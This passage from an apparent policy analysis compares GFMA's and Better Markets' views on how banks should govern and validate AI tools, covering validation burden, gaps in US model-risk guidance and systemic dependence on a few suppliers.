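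GFMA supported the practices because they were flexible. Its main fear was that national regulators would turn the examples into requirements. Its members work in many countries and already face conflicting rules and even conflicting definitions of AI. It argued that firms should use their existing systems for managing risk, and that low-risk tools don't need the same documents or human review as systems that affect customers. It also warned that elaborate precautions against extreme cyberattacks could take money away from basic security measures that are known to work.

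The argument about burden has some merit. If full validation took 200 hours and a bank had 500 minor tools, such as programs that summarise meetings, validating them all would take 100,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 50 people. A short register entry for every tool, with full validation only for the risky ones, would take far less time and still let regulators see which models many banks share.

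GFMA's case for relying on existing systems is less convincing in the United States. If Better Markets is right, SR 26-2, the revised guidance on model risk, excludes the agents that most need validation, so a bank could follow it without validating them.

Both groups want better information from suppliers and consider dependence on a few of them a problem for the whole system, but they differ over what to do first. GFMA thinks that practices at individual firms will provide a foundation for judging whether wider risks exist, while Better Markets wants authorities to monitor those risks now. The example of the twelve trading agents supports Better Markets on this point, because testing at one firm would not reveal how many others were about to sell.
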